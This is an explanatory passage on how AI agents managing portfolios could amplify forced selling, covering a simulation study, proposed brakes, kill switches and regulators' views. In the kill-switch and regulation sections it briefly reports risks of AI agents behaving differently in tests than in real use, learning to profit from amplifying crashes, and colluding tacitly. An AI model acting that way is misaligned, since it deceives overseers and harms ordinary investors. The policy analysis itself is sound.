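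Most of the proposals are still ideas. Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, ran the most detailed test, a simulation of a market in which AI agents manage ordinary people's portfolios.

### How the simulated agents trade

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes a model in which each client has an agent that runs on one of a few companies' AI models. The agent forms a view of 20 large American shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. It revises its choice of shares only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves. But it checks the risk every day and makes any trades immediately.

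Two rules in the risk check can force sales. The first is a volatility target, which half of the agents have. A client who normally keeps 60% in shares has a target of 12% a year. If the portfolio's measured volatility reaches 18%, the agent cuts the holding to 12/18 of its normal size, so it sells a third. All the agents estimate volatility by the same method from the same prices. The second is a drawdown rule, which 30% of the agents have. Under this rule, the agent sells half the client's shares once the portfolio has lost more than 15% from its peak.

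Their sales lower prices according to a square-root rule:

price fall = σ × √F

Here σ is the share's daily volatility and F is the selling that other investors have not yet absorbed, as a fraction of a normal day's volume. If volatility is 1%, unabsorbed selling of 4% of a day's volume lowers the price by 0.2%, and four times as much selling lowers it by 0.4%. New buyers absorb 5% of the remaining unabsorbed selling each day.

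### Tail losses under daily risk checks

Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading lowers the market over five days. The tail loss, which only one such period in a hundred exceeds, was 62 basis points (0.62%) when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Tripling the agents' share from 5% to 15% therefore raised the loss by only about half. This is mostly because price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, so three times the selling moves the price only 1.7 times as far.

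A regulator who watched ordinary volatility would miss the danger of forced selling by AI agents. In one simulated decade, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

For comparison, Kohli simulated a conventional robo-adviser (software that manages portfolios by fixed rules) with the same views and risk limits as the AI agents. It reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule, so most clients cannot sell on the same day. The AI agents produced tail losses 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as the robo-adviser's, depending on the agents' share of the market. These ratios are rough. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the real difference could be very small or more than twofold.

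Kohli also added the agents to actual price histories. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. They would have made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early in that long decline and began buying back before the bottom.

### Why more AI suppliers hardly help

In September 2026 one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot usage. Kohli calculates how many independent investors would have opinions as varied, on average, as those of a very large group of agents:

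N = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the share of variation in views that is personal to the client, which Kohli sets at 0.4. Of the rest, a share c is common to all companies' models. Kohli sets c at 0.48, based on the experiment by Ross and colleagues. H is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, which is 0.66 for chatbots. With these values, the formula gives 2.0 investors. Even with a very large number of tiny companies, it would give only 3.5.

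Dividing the market equally among ten suppliers, instead of keeping today's market shares, changed the tail loss by just 0.2%, well within the margin of error. Agents with similar views crowd clients into the same stocks, but an agent usually sells one stock to buy another, so these views don't make clients leave the market. The risk rules, by contrast, make many clients leave at once.

Having more model suppliers limits the damage from a fault at one of them. When Kohli made one company's models too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05% if the company served 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% if it served 10%.

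### Three brakes on the risk rules

The measures that worked in Kohli's simulation change how agents carry out their risk rules. Staged execution spreads each trade over several days, so new buyers arrive before the agent has finished. Varied thresholds give clients different volatility targets and loss limits, and make agents measure volatility over different periods, so fewer agents sell on the same day. A participation cap limits the agents' combined trading to 10% of daily volume once it passes 20%.

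| Brake, with agents managing 5% of the market | Change in tail loss | Days on which the cap applies |
|---|---|---|
| Staged execution over 5 days | −24% | no cap |
| Staged execution over 10 days | −36% | no cap |
| Varied thresholds | −52% | no cap |
| Participation cap | −35% | 14.6% |
| All three, with 5-day execution | −63% | 0.7% |

The three effects can't be added together because they act on the same sales. If staged execution removes 24% of the tail loss and varied thresholds remove 52% of what remains, together they lower the loss by about 64%. The cap then adds almost nothing, so it is mainly useful as a reserve for shocks that get past the other two. Kohli found no measurable cost to clients, and the combination still cut tail losses by 59 to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions.

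No single firm could operate the cap, because it depends on what every firm's agents are doing. Kohli proposes that firms combine their figures so that the regulator sees only the total, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. With 10 million clients, the noisy total worked as well as the exact one. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

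### Which brake suits which rule

In a simplified version of Kohli's theory, staged execution should be most effective at limiting forced selling triggered by volatility targets. Volatility estimates use squared price changes, so a 5% fall in one day adds five times as much to them as five daily falls of 1%. The total loss is about 5% either way, so staging the sales should do little to keep clients from reaching a drawdown limit.

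The full simulation gave the opposite result. Kohli ran markets in which every agent followed the same kind of rule and agents managed 10% of the market:

| Rule that triggers selling | Effect of 5-day execution | Effect of varied thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility target | −19% | −65% |
| Drawdown rule | −34% | −8%, within the margin of error |

Most of the volatility that triggers sales under volatility targets comes from outside news, which slower selling cannot change. Varying the targets makes clients respond to that news at different times and by different amounts. A drawdown rule triggers sales less often, but the sales are much larger because each affected client sells half their shares. Spreading such a sale over five days gives buyers time to arrive, so the price falls less and fewer other clients reach their limits. Varying the drawdown limits adds little because clients who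 hold different proportions of shares already reach them at different times.

### Why the cascades fade, and when they might not

For the leveraged fund in the first example, price impact was proportional to sales, so the loop gain stayed at 0.45 in every round. With square-root impact, each extra sale moves the price less than the one before, so the gain shrinks as selling builds up. If daily volatility is 1% and every 1% fall triggers further sales of 10% of a day's volume, the gain is 0.25 when unabsorbed selling equals 4% of a day's volume, 0.125 at 16% and 0.06 at 64%.

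Rising volatility counteracts this because it increases the price impact of every sale. If volatility doubles while unabsorbed selling quadruples, the gain stays at 0.25. In a harsher test, Kohli assumed that price impact could triple in a crisis as buyers withdrew. One of three simulated markets then collapsed without the brakes, but none did with them.

Real squeezes are also a reason to doubt the square-root rule. In the nickel market of March 2022, closing a given number of short positions moved the price more than 20 times as far on Tuesday as on the previous Friday. When Kohli made price impact proportional to sales and gave every agent a risk rule, the tail loss rose from 3.1% at a 5% market share to 10.5% at a 20% share.

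Borrowing would probably matter even more. Kohli's clients cannot borrow, so nobody can demand cash from them. A fund with leverage of 10 has to sell 9% of its assets after a 1% fall, whereas a client with a drawdown rule sells nothing until the loss passes 15%. The brakes might also work less well with borrowed money. A lender who expects payment the next morning is unlikely to accept a five-day sale. A clearing house also normally applies the same margin model to all its members.

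The agents' behaviour is also assumed, since they follow fixed formulas instead of running on language models, and nobody in the simulation trades ahead of them. If agents regularly spread their sales over five days, other traders could learn to spot the first day's sales and sell before the remaining ones, as some did with the portfolio insurers in 1987.

All these results come from one author, and the loss figures are noisy. Another set of runs with agents at 5% of the market gave a tail loss of 195 basis points instead of 141. The comparisons between brakes are more reliable because Kohli tested each brake on the same price histories, clients and views.

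### Kill switches and public aims

In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raises two stronger measures as subjects for research. She suggests examining kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asks whether firms could build public policy aims into their agents' objectives.

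A kill switch for all AI agents would act quickly, but it would stop buyers as well as sellers. In the earlier example with AI agents managing 2% of the market, switching them off while they are all selling cuts the total fall after a 1% shock from 20% to 1.8%. Switching them off while they are all buying makes the fall almost twice as large as it would be if they were left on. Whoever controls the switch therefore needs to know within minutes which way the agents are trading. The combined total that Kohli proposes could provide this information, if firms reported it often enough.

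A leveraged fund would still face margin calls after the switch stopped its agent. Its staff would have to find cash or sell by hand, or its broker would sell for it. Agents that expect a shutdown also have a reason to sell before it happens. The same incentive, known as the magnet effect, may have hastened China's trading halts in 2016.

Public aims could limit forced selling without a shutdown. Suppose a firm trains its agent to maximise profit minus a charge for trades that deepen a fall. The speculators in the earlier example made 0.16 by setting off forced sales, so a charge of more than 0.16 would make that strategy unattractive without affecting ordinary buyers. But a firm that left out the charge would earn more than its competitors, so regulators would have to require the charge and check that it worked. Breeden notes that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.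 Even a well-designed agent would have to sell if its lender demanded cash, unless its objective had also led it to keep a reserve.

Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has also warned that neural networks might learn that amplifying a shock is profitable, as Milliken (2024) reports in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*. Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) considers how firms' AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he called for rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong.

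Hall discussed trading agents again on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", a talk at a workshop on quantitative finance. The Bank of England lists the talk on its *Speeches* page. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims may differ. Jakubowski reported Hall's warnings about such agents the next day.

Testing and personal liability can stop a firm, before a crisis, from using an agent that profits from crashes, and they don't prevent anyone from buying. But testing one agent on its own will miss selling that happens only when other firms' agents respond.

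The Financial Stability Board's work may have a similar limit. On 10 June 2026 it opened a consultation, which Breeden mentions in her speech, on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI. Such practices can help a firm choose and supervise its agents, but they cannot by themselves prevent carefully supervised firms from selling at the same time, just as prudent margin requirements at each clearing house did not prevent the cash shortage of March 2020.

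### Automatic central bank support

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann proposed in 2024 that central banks set up facilities that automatically provide support when market stress reaches a preset level. Officials who have to meet and decide may be too slow once AI systems start selling. The rule might also prevent some of the selling. If agents expect the central bank to step in after a 10% fall, they have less reason to sell in the hope of buying back after a 20% fall.

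During the British crisis of September 2022, long-term gilt yields rose by about 1.3 percentage points in the three trading days before the Bank of England announced its purchases. A facility triggered by a one-point rise would have started a day earlier.

Unlike the other proposals, a central bank facility that lends or buys assets when prices reach a trigger would provide cash for margin calls. It would also add a buyer or lender to the market instead of removing one. However, firms may keep less cash and borrow more if they know help will arrive, and traders may try to push prices to the trigger so they can sell to the central bank. Lending at a high interest rate would discourage both better than buying at a generous price. The facility would still be of little use to firms without suitable collateral, such as the producers caught in the nickel squeeze.

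Danielsson and Uthemann also want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. A regulator could then query each firm's system for its response to a shock, combine the responses, send back the result and repeat the process. The Bank of England's exercise with about 50 firms went through two such rounds and took well over a year, while linked systems might complete hundreds of rounds in a day.

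Regulators would get a warning from these links, but somebody would still have to act on it. A firm's system might also give answers that don't match how it would trade, and speculators could learn from leaked answers which firms were close to a forced sale. Britain's plans are more modest so far. The FCA intends to use AI to analyse the firms it regulates and intervene faster, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Breeden suggests that central banks might simulate interactions between firms in a "digital twin" of the financial system.

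### Markets made up of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind look beyond existing exchanges to markets in which agents mostly deal with one another. They ask whether people will design such markets or let them grow unplanned, and how easily trouble inside them could spread to the human economy. They favour deliberate design, including auctions to share scarce resources fairly and systems for establishing which agents to trust.

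A boundary around an agent market could contain losses, much as collateral posted in advance kept most of the crypto losses of October 2025 among crypto traders. It would do little to contain losses from agents that manage pensions or savings, because their clients own ordinary shares and bonds. It could also keep outside buyers away when prices inside the market collapsed.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists destabilising feedback among the dangers of interactions between many agents. It argues that developers mostly test their systems in isolation and should also test them in groups. The most informative group test for forced selling would give agents borrowed money and a margin model that responds to their trades.

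| Proposal | Fast enough? | Reaches margin calls? | Leaves buyers free? | Hard to exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged execution | Yes | Only if lenders agree to wait | Slows them | No, later sales are predictable |
| Varied thresholds | Yes | Only if lenders vary their limits | Yes | Fairly |
| Participation cap | Yes, with live data | No | Not on days of heavy buying | No, agents can sell early |
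| Market-wide kill switch | Yes, if someone decides in time | No | No | No, agents can sell early |
| Public aims in objectives | Yes | Only through larger reserves | Yes | Depends on checks |
| Individual testing, liability and adoption practices | Only before a crisis | If tests include them | Yes | Depends on the tests |
| Automatic central bank facility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, firms may borrow more |
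| Direct links between AI systems | As a warning | As a warning | Yes | Only if answers stay secret |
| Boundary around agent markets | Yes | Only with collateral posted in advance | No, it can exclude outsiders | Unclear |
| Group tests | Only before a crisis | If they include lenders | Yes | Depends on the tests |

Varied thresholds and an automatic central bank facility would be the best combination. The thresholds would reduce the number of forced sales at any one time, and the facility would provide cash when firms still face margin calls. Regulators would also need to limit borrowing, because firms could respond to the extra safety by taking on more debt.

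### Are the existing rules enough?

There is a reasonable case for adding no special rules yet. Most financial regulation is technology-neutral, so it applies whether a person or a program makes the trade. Trading firms already use price collars and position limits, and very few let agents act with little human involvement. The journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Special rules would also be easy to avoid if a firm could call its AI agent an ordinary algorithm.

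According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall regards finance as an obvious place to test AI alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He sees a lot of value in the rules financial regulators already have for balancing profit against the public good, which they now need to apply successfully to AI trading agents.

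That may be difficult when a rule depends on what traders agreed or intended. For example, a ban on collusion that requires evidence of an agreement would not cover the algorithms Dou and colleagues simulated, which made no agreement.

Officials have also become less confident that the current approach will last. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected Parliament's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". By June she was saying that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough, and that people are unlikely to be able to approve every action an agent takes. Salem (2026), in *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, describes the FCA-commissioned Mills Review as a move away from a hands-off approach. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that increasingly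 autonomous systems could amplify volatility and cash shortages.

The low level of autonomy is a good reason to wait before building a market-wide kill switch, which could do harm if used at the wrong moment. It is a weaker reason to delay varying risk thresholds, because the forced sales in Kohli's simulation come from simple risk rules that software can already follow without an autonomous agent, or to delay collecting data on agents' combined trades, because a regulator would need several years of that data to set a sensible cap.
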